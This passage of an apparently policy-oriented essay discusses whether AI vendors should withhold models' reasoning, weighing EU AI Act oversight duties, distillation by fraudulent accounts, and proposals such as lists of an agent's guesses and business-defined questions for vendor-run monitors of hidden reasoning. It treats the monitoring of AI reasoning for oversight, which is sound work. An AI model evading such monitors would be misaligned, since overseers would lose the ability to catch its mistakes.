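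A company that builds a high-risk system on another vendor's model must still ensure that people can oversee the system. Article 53 of the EU AI Act entitles the company to documentation of the model's abilities and limits, but it protects the vendor's trade secrets and doesn't mention the reasoning behind individual outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. An organization could provide that explanation without seeing the model's reasoning.

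So a company could display a model's reasoning and still violate Article 14, or hide it and comply, depending on whether the person in charge can notice a problem and stop it. If the person overseeing a particular system could do that only by reading the reasoning, a model whose vendor withholds it would be a poor choice for that system.

### Could partial access serve both sides?

Preventing copying mainly benefits the vendor. It may also protect the public from models without safeguards, but it doesn't help a user notice that an agent is about to buy the wrong tickets. Monitoring and filtering do protect users, but they only require vendors to avoid training the reasoning and to remove dangerous or private passages. Preventing copying is therefore the only strong reason to withhold nearly all the raw text from the user who assigned the task.

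Someone investigating a mistake needs the reasoning from only one run, far less than a competitor needs to train a model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the student model's MATH500 score rose from 67.0% with 5,000 problems to 77.6% with 10,000 and 80.8% with 15,000. A vendor could let customers read the filtered reasoning behind a purchase they dispute without revealing enough to train a useful model.

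Limiting how many runs each account can open would not be enough. Even with a limit of one run a month, the owners of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's report could collect 24,000 runs in the first month. The vendor would also need to check who was asking, and perhaps ask for evidence of the loss. OpenAI already checks the identity of some organizations that want summaries, so identity checks are feasible for businesses, but they would be more of a burden for a family with a $60 complaint.

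Access to the reasoning after the purchase can't prevent it. To help users catch mistakes beforehand, the vendor could have the summarizing model list the agent's guesses, such as "No youth price found, used $25." Javaheri and colleagues warn that anything detailed enough to reconstruct the reasoning can help a competitor, but a list of guesses leaves out nearly all the steps, so it would teach a competitor's model almost nothing about solving problems.

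Businesses could also write their own questions for a monitor that the vendor runs on the hidden reasoning. A travel agency might ask whether the AI agent used any price it had not seen on a page, and hold the payment if the answer is yes. OpenAI's own monitors already work by answering such questions. The agency would have to trust the vendor's answers, but an outside assessor could compare a sample of them with the raw reasoning.
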